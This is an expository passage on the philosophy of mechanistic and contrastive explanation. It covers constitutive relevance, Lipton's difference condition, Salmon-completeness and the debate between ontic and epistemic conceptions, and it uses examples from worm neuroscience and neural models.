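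Their main test compared the program with an established program for causal inference on more than 9,500 random tables, and the results agreed in every case. But those tables had only one level, so the comparison tested how mLCA handles causes, not constituents. For multi-level data, they confirmed on several examples that the program's results included the original model. The program also requires data without errors and lets each lower-level factor help constitute at most one factor above it. The second restriction suits biology poorly, since one part often does several jobs.

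### How the theories compare

| Theory | Does it exclude irrelevant parts? | Does it handle redundant parts? | Can researchers gather the evidence? | Is constitution distinct from causation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual manipulability | Fully only if the test is necessary for relevance | Only if experimenters block the backup | Not as stated, since the top-down intervention seems impossible | Yes, by design |
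| Causal betweenness, with matched experiments | The definition does, but the experiments never do | The experiments can miss them | Yes | Only as part to whole, if at all |
| No De-Coupling | Yes, but it may also exclude real components in a chain | Yes | Only provisionally, through open-ended testing | Yes |
| Regularity theories | Correlates, if the factors vary enough, but not standing conditions | Yes | Often incompletely, and someone must assign the levels first | Only through parthood and levels |

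No theory does well on all four tests. The first and third are hard to satisfy together because, to exclude a part, a theory has to cover every relevant intervention or combination of factors, and nobody can try them all. Matched experiments are practical largely because they show only that a part belongs, not that it doesn't.

The fourth test matters most to people who agree with Craver's 2007 book that constitutive explanation is a distinct type of explanation. Baumgartner and Casini argue that their theory passes because of its logical form. On standard accounts, one thing causes another if a suitable intervention exists, whereas on their theory, constitution requires that no intervention can separate the phenomenon from its constituents. In this respect constitution is more like causal irrelevance than causation, although a phenomenon does depend on its constituents. This contrast shows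 that the definitions differ, but it is weaker evidence that the world contains two relations. The case for two relations depends heavily on Parthood, and Baumgartner and Casini concede that Parthood isn't conclusive, because few theories of causation explicitly forbid causes and effects to overlap. A biologist who only wants to know which neurons make the worm reverse could leave open whether constitution and causation are distinct.

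## Why-questions that ask for a contrast

Theories of constitutive relevance try to say which parts of a worm belong to the mechanism for its reversal. But someone who asks why the worm reversed seldom wants to hear about all of them, and two people can ask the question in the same words and want different answers. Philosophers first studied this problem with ordinary causes. Their favourite example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which asks different things depending on the stress:

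- Why did Adam *eat* the apple (rather than throw it away)?
- Why did Adam eat the *apple* (rather than some other fruit)?
- Why did *Adam* eat the apple (rather than Satan)?

Stressing a different word in "Why did Adam eat the apple?" changes the foil, which is the alternative being contrasted with the same fact. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the stress is on "eat". It's a poor answer if the stress is on "apple", since a pear would also have filled him. Eve's offering him an apple explains that better. If the stress is on "Adam", his hunger explains why he, rather than Satan, ate it only if Satan wasn't hungry too.

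Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, traces the topic to a 1972 paper on contrastive statements by Fred Dretske. Bas van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel applied it to explanation in 1980 and 1981. Van Fraassen credited the apple example to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson. In Garfinkel's example, a priest asks the bank robber Willy Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the priest wants to know why he robs banks rather than leading an honest life.

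### Van Fraassen's three factors

For van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to begin with a theory of such questions. He identifies a why-question with three things, *Q* = ⟨*P*ₖ, *X*, *R*⟩:

- The topic, *P*ₖ, is the proposition that the questioner wants explained.
- The contrast class, *X*, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The topic is the fact, and the other members are the foils.
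- The relevance relation, *R*, determines what sort of reason the questioner is asking for.

Suppose an engineer at a power station asks why a conductor is warped. The engineer might be asking why this conductor is warped when another stayed straight, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. The engineer might want to know the events that led to the warping, the standing conditions that made it possible, such as a strong magnetic field, or even the purpose it serves. For the worm, the relevance relation determines whether an answer should describe the neurons that carry out the reversal, the hair that set it off, or what the worm gains by backing away.

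A direct answer has the form "*P*ₖ in contrast to the rest of *X* because *A*". It asserts that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false and that *A* is true. On van Fraassen's view, "because" adds only that *A* bears the relation *R* to the topic and the contrast class. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that unless van Fraassen restricts *R*, anything can explain anything.

A why-question can also be mistaken. Such a question arises only if what people already accept implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and doesn't rule out every relevant answer. Someone who asks why a worm went backward rather than forward, when it actually went forward, needs a correction rather than an explanation.

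Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. An answer can favour the topic even while making it less probable. In an example adapted from his, ten of a thousand possible outcomes have a probability of 0.099 each. New information lowers the probability of one of the ten to 0.09 and divides the remaining probability equally among the other 999 outcomes, giving each about 0.0009. That outcome is now slightly less probable than before, but about a hundred times as probable as any rival. Van Fraassen admits that he has no exact formula for favouring, and says he is less confident in this part of his theory than in his account of the questions.

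### How a foil selects among causes

The most developed account of how a foil selects among causes comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, considers a famine in India. A farmer there might blame a drought, while an official of the World Health Organization might blame the government for not storing enough food. Both are causes of the famine, but they answer different questions. If other countries also had a drought that year but had stored food, the causes compare as follows:

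| | India, this year | India, other years | Other countries, this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | Yes | No | Yes |
| Too little stored food | Yes | Yes | No |
| Famine | Yes | No | No |

The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It doesn't explain why India had a famine when the other countries didn't, because they had a drought too. India's lack of stored food explains that contrast, but not the contrast between years, since its stores were always low.

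Lipton states the general rule as a "difference condition". Lyons (2006) quotes it from the second edition of Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation*. An explanation of why P rather than Q must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q". This difference has two parts:

- something that caused P
- "the absence of a corresponding event in the case of not-Q"

Here P is the famine in India this year and Q is a famine there in another year. The drought is a cause of P, and no drought occurred in the other year.

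Lipton modelled his condition on Mill's method of difference, a way of discovering causes by comparing cases that are alike in all but one respect. Suppose Smith contracts paresis, a partial paralysis that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If the only plausible difference in their medical histories is that Smith had syphilis, a doctor can infer that syphilis causes paresis. Lipton's condition uses the same comparison to explain an effect whose cause is already known. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis. But if a third man, Doe, also had syphilis and didn't develop paresis, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain why he rather than Doe has paresis.

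Lipton thinks such comparisons are a substitute for one that nobody can make, between Smith as he is and Smith as he would have been without paresis. The question of what would have been different about Smith's past is too vague to answer on its own. Using Jones as the foil makes it more definite by holding fixed whatever the two men share, including things the questioner doesn't know about. Contrasts are useful for repairs for the same reason. If a car belches black smoke, many of the causes also keep the engine running, and removing one of those might just stop the car. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally directs attention to the fault.

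David Lewis had already proposed a different rule. In *Causal Explanation*, he holds that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, and that a foil narrows down which information to give. In Lipton's summary of the rule, an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it doesn't explain the contrast, because it would equally have been a cause of his going to any of the others.

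Lipton objects that Lewis's test accepts causes that don't explain the contrast. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. Monash's invitation would still pass the test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne. Likewise, if Smith and Jones both had syphilis, Smith's syphilis would not have caused paresis in Jones, so the test wrongly allows it to explain why only Smith developed paresis. Lipton's condition rules out both explanations, since Oxford's invitation corresponds to Monash's and Jones's syphilis corresponds to Smith's.

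The difference condition has gaps, most of which Lipton points out himself. It doesn't define "corresponding". For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that doesn't help explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. The condition also works best when there are two actual cases to compare. Mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls because the temperature rises, but there need not be a second thermometer in which it fell. Fact and foil usually differ in several ways, and some of these differences may have opposing effects.

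Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, adds Garfinkel's example of a fox that kills a rabbit in a place full of foxes. The fox's position just beforehand was a cause of the rabbit's death, but if that fox had missed, another would probably have caught the rabbit. The large number of foxes therefore better explains why the rabbit died rather than survived. The fox's position might still explain why that fox, rather than another, killed the rabbit.

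### Does "P rather than Q" just mean "P and not Q"?

In 1988 Dennis Temple argued that contrasts add nothing, because "P rather than Q" means only "P and not Q". On this view, explaining why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away means explaining why he ate it and why he didn't throw it away. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, points out that this is awkward when P and Q can't both be true, because "P and not Q" is then logically equivalent to P, and adding the foil Q leaves the question unchanged.

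Changing the foil can change the answer. In one of Lipton's examples, Johnson wins a race held at high altitude. Johnson runs especially well at altitude and Christie doesn't, so the altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but it doesn't explain why he won rather than Williams, who also runs especially well at altitude.

Lipton also argued that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. He went to see the play *Jumpers* one night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If Temple were right, explaining the contrast would include explaining the fact, so the contrast could never be easier to explain.

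John Carroll, who shared Temple's view, replied that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) finds this implausible, since someone might hate contemporary plays but hate older ones more. That preference could explain why they chose one play over the other, but not why they went to the theatre at all.

In 1999, Christopher Hitchcock proposed a better way of doing without contrasts. To explain why P rather than Q, he says, is to explain why P, given that either P or Q. If we assume Lipton saw one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain which one he saw. This handles the *Jumpers* example, but it abandons Temple's idea that there are two things to explain. As Gijsbers notes, once we assume that exactly one of P and Q is true, explaining P also explains why not Q.

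Temple's analysis works better when P and Q are compatible, as they are for Smith and Jones. Gijsbers thinks this contrast combines two questions, why Smith got paresis rather than staying well and why Jones stayed well rather than getting it. The same generalisation about syphilis answers both. He thinks the dispute lasted partly because Temple's defenders relied on examples like this one, while "rather than" has a different function in the example of the plays.

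### Is there always a foil?

Contrastivists such as van Fraassen and Garfinkel hold that every why-question has a foil, even if nobody mentions it. Khalifa, who calls himself a "card-carrying explanatory contrastivist", gives the example of Jane, who did well in chemistry. Explaining why Jane rather than John did well is quite different from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than biology. Contrastivists conclude that until someone specifies the foil, there is no definite question to answer. But examples like this don't prove that every question is ambiguous. Someone who thinks there are plain why-questions can say that each answer gives part of the explanation of Jane's success, and that different people want different parts.

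Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick argue that a person can ask why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it wasn't red. A contrastivist can easily reply that the foil is all the other colours. Gijsbers therefore considers a harder case, in which someone asks why there is a green flame here and rejects every proposed foil. The contrastivist can then only suggest "rather than there not being one", the sort of addition David-Hillel Ruben called "a tedious pleonasm". It adds nothing because a foil is supposed to limit what the answer must cover, and "either there is a green flame here or there isn't" doesn't do that.

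Lewis has another reason to accept plain why-questions. An atom of radon-222 has a 50% chance of decaying within 3.825 days. If one does, he would say that nothing in its history explains why it decayed rather than surviving, since its history would have been the same either way. Physicists can still say how the atom came to exist and what made it unstable, which is information about the causal history of its decay. Lewis concludes that chance events have plain explanations but not contrastive ones. A contrastivist could answer that the physicists have a foil in mind, such as a stable atom, which would not have decayed.

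Gijsbers defended contrastivism in 2011, but by 2018 he thought the dispute was merely verbal. On his later view, a full explanation of P, which nobody ever gives, would cite everything that made a difference to P, and an explanation of "P rather than Q" is the part of it that deals with Q. Suppose someone sees a colleague, Peter, fall past a third-floor window and asks why. A true answer is that Peter was passing the fifth floor a second earlier with nothing to stop him. Together with the laws of motion, this may be sufficient for his passing the third floor, but it leaves out how he came to be falling.

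The explanations people actually give are all partial, but Gijsbers argues that this doesn't favour the contrastivists, because people can't fully answer contrastive questions either. The list of things that made a difference between Peter's falling and his being safely indoors also has no obvious end. Both sides must therefore accept partial answers, and Gijsbers thinks they disagree only about which kind deserves the name "explanation".

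Shan replies that if this is right, the distinction has little use, because nobody has ever given a non-contrastive explanation. This is a fair criticism of the labels, but it doesn't affect Gijsbers's point that a foil limits what an answer has to include. Mechanistic explanation needs only that point, which holds whether or not every question has a foil.

### Back to the worm

Most of these examples concern causes of single events. Lipton's 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation* also covers regularities, such as smoking's causing cancer, which people explain by describing a mechanism that links the cause to the effect. Contrasts can select among the parts of a mechanism too. A worm stroked near the head crawls backward, when it might have stayed still or crawled forward. The VA and DA motor neurons drive backward crawling, and two other classes, VB and DB, drive forward crawling. In simplified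 form:

| | Crawling backward | Staying still | Crawling forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body muscles contract in waves | Yes | No | Yes |
| VA and DA drive the muscles | Yes | No | No |
| VB and DB drive the muscles | No | No | Yes |

The contracting muscles help explain why the worm backs away rather than staying still, but not why it goes backward rather than forward. The silence of VB and DB helps explain only the direction, while the activity of VA and DA helps explain both the movement and its direction.

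The muscles are components of the mechanism for the reversal even when an answer leaves them out. Lewis says something similar about causes. People who blame a crash on a bald tyre, a drunk driver or the driver's upbringing can agree that its causal history includes all three, and disagree only about which matters most for their purposes. On this view, a foil selects from a set of components that some other test has already identified. Craver and Kaplan give contrasts a larger role, using them to define what a complete explanation must include.

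Lipton's condition needs a change before it can apply to questions like these. It requires a cause of P, but if P is the worm's whole response, the firing of VA and DA is part of P and so can't cause it. The obvious change is to require a component of the response that has no corresponding activity in the foil. Lipton's 2004 wording allows this because it mentions "the case of not-Q". In 1990 he had used "history" instead of "case", and "history" suits earlier causes better than parts.

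What counts as "corresponding" depends on how we describe the parts. If the component is "motor neurons firing", a worm crawling forward has a corresponding activity, so the neurons don't explain why a worm crawls backward rather than forward. If the component is "VA and DA firing", a worm crawling forward has no corresponding activity, so the neurons do explain it. The finer description is clearly better here because it captures what differs between the two directions. But the foil doesn't always settle how to divide up the parts. One quarter of a VA neuron is also active when the worm goes backward and quiet when it goes forward, so Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons satisfy the condition as well as whole neurons do.

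## Contrasts and how much detail a complete explanation needs

In 2020, Craver and Kaplan used contrasts to say when a mechanistic explanation is complete. They were responding to critics who thought mechanists had to believe that more detail about a mechanism always improves an explanation. That belief would conflict with scientific practice, because scientists usually leave out most of what they know about a mechanism when they explain something.

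The critics had some grounds for the charge. Kaplan wrote in 2011 that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal, and Craver ranked an ideally complete description above other models. Craver denies holding the view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* report his reply that he had already called such a description unwieldy and had accepted that scientists omit details for good practical reasons. The notes also ask how to think about an ideal that perhaps nobody should ever reach. Craver's reply does not answer the whole charge, because the critics think many details would add nothing to an explanation even if they were easy to include.

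### Explanations that leave out almost everything

In 2014, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice developed this objection using "minimal models", which have very little in common with the systems they are used to explain. One of their examples is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population of 100 females and 50 males produces 200 offspring. On average, each female has two offspring and each male has four. Parents who have more sons will therefore tend to have more grandchildren, so a tendency to produce sons spreads until the sexes are equally common. The explanation assumes that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, but it includes nothing about chromosomes, mating behaviour or any other detail of how a particular species produces them.

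Their other example is a model of fluids in which imaginary particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. When particles meet, simple rules conserve their number and momentum. No real fluid is like this, yet the model reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, such as the faster flow in the middle of a pipe. Batterman and Rice think the model explains these patterns because physicists can show that the details that differ from fluid to fluid make no difference to flow at this scale. They deny that it explains them by accurately describing a few features of real fluids.

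Mazviita Chirimuuta's case, also from 2014, comes from neuroscience. A "canonical neural computation" is a calculation that many brain areas carry out, often with different circuits. The main example is normalisation, in which a neuron's response depends on its own input relative to the input of a whole group of neurons. In a simplified form:

*R* = *D* / (*σ* + *S*)

Here *R* is the neuron's response, *D* is its own input, *S* is the total input to the group, and *σ* is a constant. If *D* is 20, *S* is 40 and *σ* is 10, the response is 0.40. Doubling every input raises it only to about 0.44. Neuroscientists have used equations like this for the fruit fly's sense of smell and for the visual cortex of mammals. Chirimuuta argues that we can explain this behavior by showing that it carries information efficiently, given the limit on how fast a neuron can fire, and that describing the circuits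 would not improve the explanation.

### Completeness for a contrast

Craver and Kaplan reply that only *relevant* detail improves an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast between a fact, P, and a foil, P′. The Salmon-complete mechanism for P versus P′, named after Wesley Salmon, is the set of all and only the factors relevant to that contrast. An explanation can therefore depart from this standard by omitting a factor that makes a difference to the contrast or by including one that doesn't.

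Suppose a neuron fires and its voltage peaks at 30 millivolts. It fired rather than staying at rest because incoming signals pushed its voltage past the threshold. The neuron could not have fired without sodium in the surrounding fluid, but the sodium concentration is irrelevant to this contrast because it would have been the same if the neuron had stayed at rest. The concentration becomes relevant if someone asks why the voltage peaked at 30 millivolts rather than at 44, as it might have done in saltier fluid. The strength of the incoming signals is irrelevant to that second contrast, because once a neuron has passed its threshold, stronger signals make little difference to its peak voltage.

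Salmon-completeness is a norm for what belongs to the mechanism, which Craver and Kaplan distinguish from what any particular model has to include. A model that leaves out relevant factors may be easier to teach, to calculate with or to apply to many systems. They regard these as virtues, but not explanatory ones. A person's knowledge of a mechanism can also be spread over several models, each covering part of it. In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein argues that many disputes in this field arise partly because people confuse questions about mechanisms, about representations of them and about explanation. The charge about detail is an example, since "complete" could describe a mechanism, a representation or an explanation.

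The reply deals well with much of the critics' evidence. How a species' chromosomes work is irrelevant to why it has equal numbers of males and females rather than twice as many females, provided that parents can vary in how many sons they have. In the case of normalisation, whether the circuits are relevant depends on the question. They are relevant to why a neuron's response levels off rather than rising in step with its input, but they may be irrelevant to why so many brains came to use the same computation. That second question is about origins and calls for an etiological explanation.

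The reply doesn't answer Batterman and Rice's question of why the differences between fluids make no difference to the flow. Someone could list all and only the factors relevant to the flow of water, and do the same for oil, without explaining why two such different liquids flow alike.

### What is a mechanism for a contrast?

Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel agree with Craver and Kaplan that completeness depends on a contrast. But in a 2021 chapter they raise three problems with the idea that there are mechanisms *for* contrasts.

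The "odd ontology" problem is that a contrast is a strange thing for a mechanism to be responsible for. A worm's reversal happens at a particular place and time, and the firing of the neuron ALML is part of it. "Reversing rather than staying still" is not an event of this kind, because half of it, the staying still, never happened. It is therefore hard to see how a neuron's firing could be part of it.

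Changing the foil also seems to change the mechanism, which leads to the "multiplication of mechanisms". A single reversal would have one mechanism for why the worm reversed rather than staying still, another for why it reversed rather than going forward, and one more for each other thing it might have done. But biologists who study the touch response think they are investigating one mechanism and asking different questions about it.

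Some defenders of the ontic conception hold that a mechanism in the world is itself the explanation. This raises the "ontic completeness" problem. A mechanism can't be missing any of its own parts, so it is unclear how an explanation could ever be incomplete in the way a description is when it leaves parts out.

Craver and Kaplan could reply that "the Salmon-complete mechanism" is only a label for the facts that a complete answer would include. This would remove most of the oddity, but they would also concede Kohár and Krickel's main point, that the mechanism belongs to the phenomenon and the contrast only selects from it.

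### Comparing the fact with the foil

Kohár and Krickel's repair gives each phenomenon one mechanism, whatever the foil. Being a component of it is necessary for a part to be relevant to a contrast, but not sufficient. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023), in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations*, set out the procedure for a neuron whose voltage always peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher:

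1. Identify the mechanism for this neuron's pulse.
2. Identify the mechanisms for pulses that peak above 30 millivolts.
3. Among those, find the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between the actual mechanism and this similar one that all the mechanisms for higher peaks share.

The list is the explanation. Krickel and colleagues present the procedure as an ideal because in practice scientists have only samples of the possible mechanisms and must generalise from them.

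The third step needs a measure of similarity. Kohár and Krickel borrow one from computer science, where the "edit distance" between two words is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other. Turning "dogged" into "froggy" takes four changes: add an "f" at the front, change the first "d" to "r", change the "e" to "y" and delete the last "d". Kohár and Krickel similarly compare two mechanisms by counting the changes to their constituents that would turn one into the other.

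Strictly, the last step makes the third unnecessary. A difference that *all* the mechanisms for higher peaks share is also a difference from the most similar one. Finding the most similar mechanism shortens the search, because it leaves fewer differences to check, but it doesn't change the final list.

The last step has a large effect on how abstract the answer will be. At the peak of the pulse, the sodium flowing in balances the potassium flowing out. If we ignore small leaks, the voltage at that moment is:

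*V* = (*g*ₙₐ*V*ₙₐ + *g*ₖ*V*ₖ) / (*g*ₙₐ + *g*ₖ)

Each *g* measures how easily that ion crosses the membrane at the peak, and *V*ₙₐ and *V*ₖ are the voltages at which sodium and potassium would stop flowing. Suppose sodium crosses four times as easily as potassium, *V*ₙₐ is 56 millivolts and *V*ₖ is −74. The peak is then (4 × 56 − 74) / 5 = 30 millivolts. At room temperature, doubling the sodium outside the neuron raises *V*ₙₐ by about 17.5 millivolts, which would raise the peak to 44 if nothing else changed. If the sodium outside stayed the same but sodium crossed nine times as easily as potassium, the peak would rise to 43.

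The only difference that all higher peaks share is therefore a higher value for the whole expression on the right. Some occur without extra sodium, and some without a more permeable membrane. So sodium concentration appears on the list by itself if the foil is the peak this neuron would have reached in saltier fluid, but not if the foil is "any higher peak".

Krickel and colleagues welcome this result because it lets a mechanistic explanation be abstract without being incomplete. They add that an answer must be specific enough to separate the actual mechanism from those for the foil, and general enough to cover everything those mechanisms have in common. One of their examples is the hypothesis that signals pass from one group of neurons to another, rather than failing to, because the two groups are synchronised, so that signals arrive when the receiving neurons are most excitable. This hypothesis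 leaves out the number of neurons and the length of their fibres.

This example also shows a difficulty with the procedure. Signals can fail to pass because the groups are out of step, but also because a drug has blocked the synapses or someone has cut the fibres. If the foil includes all these cases, they don't all share a lack of synchrony, and the hypothesis fails the last step. Similarly, a worm may stay still because its touch neurons are dead, its interneurons are silent or its muscles are paralysed, and perhaps these cases share only the fact that the muscles don't contract in waves. That would make ALML irrelevant to why the worm moved. A defender can restrict the foil, for instance to healthy worms that nobody touched, but the explanation then depends on a restriction that people seldom state when they ask the question.

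### Alzheimer's disease and the brain's hubs

Krickel and colleagues apply the account to Alzheimer's disease. Some patients have cognitive deficits, while others at the same point in the illness don't. The foil here is another patient with the disease, not a healthy person. Misfolded proteins in the brain are a feature of the disease, but Krickel and colleagues say that what happens at the level of proteins can't explain this difference between patients.

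In 2017, Yu and colleagues looked for the difference in the organisation of the whole brain. They used magnetic recordings of brain activity to build a network of 90 regions for each person. The network had five layers, one for each frequency band, and the links within a layer showed how closely the regions' oscillations were synchronised. A hub is a region with many strong links across all the layers. In patients, the regions that are hubs in healthy brains had lost the most connectivity. Patients in whom these regions were less central also tended to do worse on cognitive tests.

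"The hubs are less central" is a topological description, which means it describes the pattern of connections and not the cells that make them. Carlos Zednik had argued that such explanations are mechanism sketches. If so, scientists should be able to improve them by replacing the topological terms with details about particular connections. Krickel and colleagues disagree, because brains with very different connections can lose the same amount of centrality. A list of every connection in every patient would obscure the one thing that the patients with deficits have in common. On their view, the topological description is already the best way to state the relevant difference.

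The study doesn't yet establish this explanation because, as Krickel and colleagues acknowledge, its results are correlational. They recommend following patients over time and modelling how damage to hubs spreads. They also allow that further details could be relevant, such as exactly how much centrality a patient has lost. The example supports the claim that a complete explanation *can* be abstract, whether or not damaged hubs turn out to cause cognitive decline.

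### How far down does relevance reach?

Even if mechanists need not include every detail about the components, a critic can raise the same objection about lower levels. If describing neurons improves an explanation of the worm's behaviour, describing their channels should improve it more, and describing the channels' atoms more still. Franklin-Hall had already raised a similar problem, which Kohár and Krickel call the "vertical" version of the objection. They think that the first level down is clearly relevant, as the activity of the hippocampus is to spatial memory, and that the lowest is clearly not, since nobody explains memory by quarks. Mechanists still have to say where between these levels relevance stops.

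James Woodward's related idea of conditional irrelevance is that a lower-level detail is irrelevant if, once the higher-level facts are fixed, changing it makes no further difference to what needs explaining. Kohár and Krickel find this convincing, but as an answer to a different question from theirs. Woodward compares separate explanations at different levels and asks when the higher-level one is at least as good. Kohár and Krickel ask when going down another level improves a single explanation, which may already span several levels.

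Their answer is to repeat the comparison between fact and foil at the lower level. If a component's own mechanism has the same constituents in both cases, the edit distance is zero and describing that mechanism adds nothing to the explanation. For example, a worm's muscles contract whichever way it crawls, so someone asking about its direction has no reason to look at the proteins that make a muscle cell contract.

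The answer works less well for components that differ between fact and foil. The VA motor neurons are active only when the worm goes backward, so some channels are open and some ions move in one case but not the other. The requirement that differences be shared excludes the exact path of each ion, because no two reversals will match in that respect, but it doesn't exclude the opening of the channels. Yet once we know that the VA neurons are firing, the channels seem to add little to an explanation of the worm's direction. Woodward's test would exclude them if different channels could have produced the same firing, so Kohár and Krickel may need something like it after all.

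### Abstraction within the mechanism

Boone and Piccinini argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* that every adequate mechanistic explanation, even an ideally complete one, involves abstraction, though critics often treat abstraction as a departure from mechanistic explanation. Scientists usually want to explain something fairly general, such as how worms of a species respond to touch, so they have to identify what produces the response in all of them and leave out the peculiarities of individual worms.

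Boone and Piccinini say that abstraction can identify complex components, subsets of their causal powers, and the ways in which they are organised. The worm's touch neuron ALML illustrates all three. Treating ALML as one component means ignoring how its molecules are arranged at a given moment. ALML also consumes oxygen and takes up space, but only its power to respond to touch and signal to other cells matters to the reversal. The explanation must include which cells it signals to, but not the exact curve of its fibre through the body.

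Boone and Piccinini give the abstraction an "ontic role", beyond its convenience for the person giving the explanation, because it picks out the features of the world that produce the general phenomenon. A logical point in their favour is that removing a condition from a generalisation makes it more informative, as long as it is still true. For example, "worms with working touch neurons back away when touched" is more informative than "worms with working touch neurons and slightly curved fibres back away when touched", because it also covers worms whose fibres are straight.

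### Checking that nothing is missing

None of this gives scientists a way to tell whether they have found all the relevant factors. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, observes that mechanists ask for all the relevant features of a mechanism, with no gaps between stages, but don't specify how to show that an explanation meets this standard. Baetu proposes mathematical simulation. Researchers write equations for the components, properties and organisation they have described, then check whether the simulated mechanism can produce the phenomenon. If it can't, something in the description is missing or wrong.

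A diagram is often not enough to settle this. In 2000, Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler put three genes into bacteria, each of which made a protein that repressed the next gene in a ring. They wanted the levels of the proteins to rise and fall in turn. In a simplified model, the level *p*₁ of the first protein changes at this rate, and the other two follow the same pattern:

d*p*₁/d*t* = *α* / (1 + *p*₃ⁿ) − *p*₁

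The number *α* is the fastest rate at which the gene can make the protein, and *n* describes how sharply the gene shuts down as its repressor, *p*₃, builds up. The last term is the breakdown of the protein. If *α* is 10 and *n* is 2, all three proteins settle at a level of 2, where production balances breakdown (10 / (1 + 2²) = 2). If *n* is 3, they keep rising and falling from almost any starting levels. The diagram of three genes in a ring is the same in both cases, so someone with only the diagram could not tell whether it left out something needed for the oscillation. Elowitz and Leibler used a fuller model to plan their experiment, and altered the proteins to break down faster because this favoured oscillation in the model.

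In Craver's terms, a successful simulation establishes only a how-possibly model, because a different set of components might do equally well. A model with enough adjustable parameters can also fit data for the wrong reasons. Measuring those parameters separately before running the simulation makes the test much stronger.

Baetu's test also checks whether a list of components is sufficient for the phenomenon, which is slightly different from Salmon-completeness. A simulation of how the body regulates the concentration of its blood might work with only one kidney, even though most people have two that contribute, and adding an irrelevant organ would not make it fail. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as experiments on the components themselves, to find out whether their list contains all and only the relevant ones.

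## Whether an explanation is a thing in the world or a representation

Schafer's review explains why a worm backs away from a touch, but people might also say that the firing of the worm's touch neurons explains it. The review is a text, while such neurons were firing long before anyone studied them. Philosophers who hold an ontic conception of explanation think that the neurons and their activities are the explanation and that the review describes it. Those who hold an epistemic conception think that the explanation is the review's description of the neurons.

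### Origins in a debate about chance

In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon recalls that articles by D. H. Mellor in 1976 and Alberto Coffa in 1977 led him to distinguish three conceptions of explanation. On the modal conception, which he found in Mellor, an explanation shows that an event had to happen, given what came before. On the epistemic conception, which Coffa found in Carl Hempel, it shows that people should have expected the event. On the ontic conception, which Coffa preferred, it shows how the event fits into patterns that exist in the world, whether or not anyone could have expected it.

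These conceptions would be hard to tell apart if earlier events guaranteed everything that happened, but they differ over radioactive decay. An atom of radon-222 has less than a 1% chance of decaying in the next hour. Suppose it does decay. Nothing made this happen, so the modal conception seems to leave it unexplained, although Mellor tried to allow for degrees of necessity. Hempel would also have rejected any explanation, because the event was so improbable. But the decay fits a law that gives the atom's exact chance of decaying, and on the ontic conception this is enough to explain it.

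According to Craver's *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (2014), Coffa also objected that Hempel defined the probabilities in statistical explanations relative to what scientists already know. Whether something explained an event would then depend partly on scientists' beliefs, which Coffa found unacceptable.

Salmon was surprised to find both ideas in a single essay by Hempel, published in 1965. Near the beginning, Hempel treats an explanation as an argument that an event was to be expected. By the end, he treats explaining as showing that events "fit into a nomic nexus", a network of laws. Salmon preferred "causal" to "nomic", and with that change the phrase fairly summarizes his own view.

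### Two ontic claims

Showing where an event fits is something that people do. Yet Salmon also wrote in 1989 that explanations exist in the world, and that the explanation of a fact is whatever produced it. He added that a defender of the ontic conception could equally well say that an explanation consists of sentences reporting such facts. Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, observes that later philosophers mostly followed the first way of speaking. The two ways correspond to different claims:

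- An explanation is itself a portion of the world's causal structure, such as the firing of ALML.
- A good explanation shows where a phenomenon sits in that structure.

Someone can accept the second claim and reject the first, because a diagram of the worm's touch circuit shows where the reversal fits into the causal structure but is still a representation.

The word "epistemic" changed its meaning too. Salmon applied it to theories on which explaining means making an event expected, transmitting information or answering a why-question, as in van Fraassen's theory. Bechtel and others now apply it to the view that explanations are representations, which can describe causes as easily as laws. Bokulich, in *Representing and Explaining*, therefore distinguishes an *account* of explanation, a view about how explanations work, from a *conception*, a view about what they are. The flagpole's shadow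 shows that the two are independent:

| | Explanations are things in the world | Explanations are representations |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations work by causes | The pole's blocking of the light | A description of how the pole blocks the light |
| Explanations work by laws | The law that light travels in straight lines | A derivation of the shadow's length from that law |

### Craver's four senses of "explain"

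Craver defends the first ontic claim by looking at how people use the word "explain". His examples all concern the action potential, the electrical pulse in a neuron:

- Jon, who teaches neuroscience, explains it to his class.
- The flow of ions across the neuron's membrane explains it.
- Hodgkin and Huxley's model explains it.
- Jon's mental representation of the mechanism explains it.

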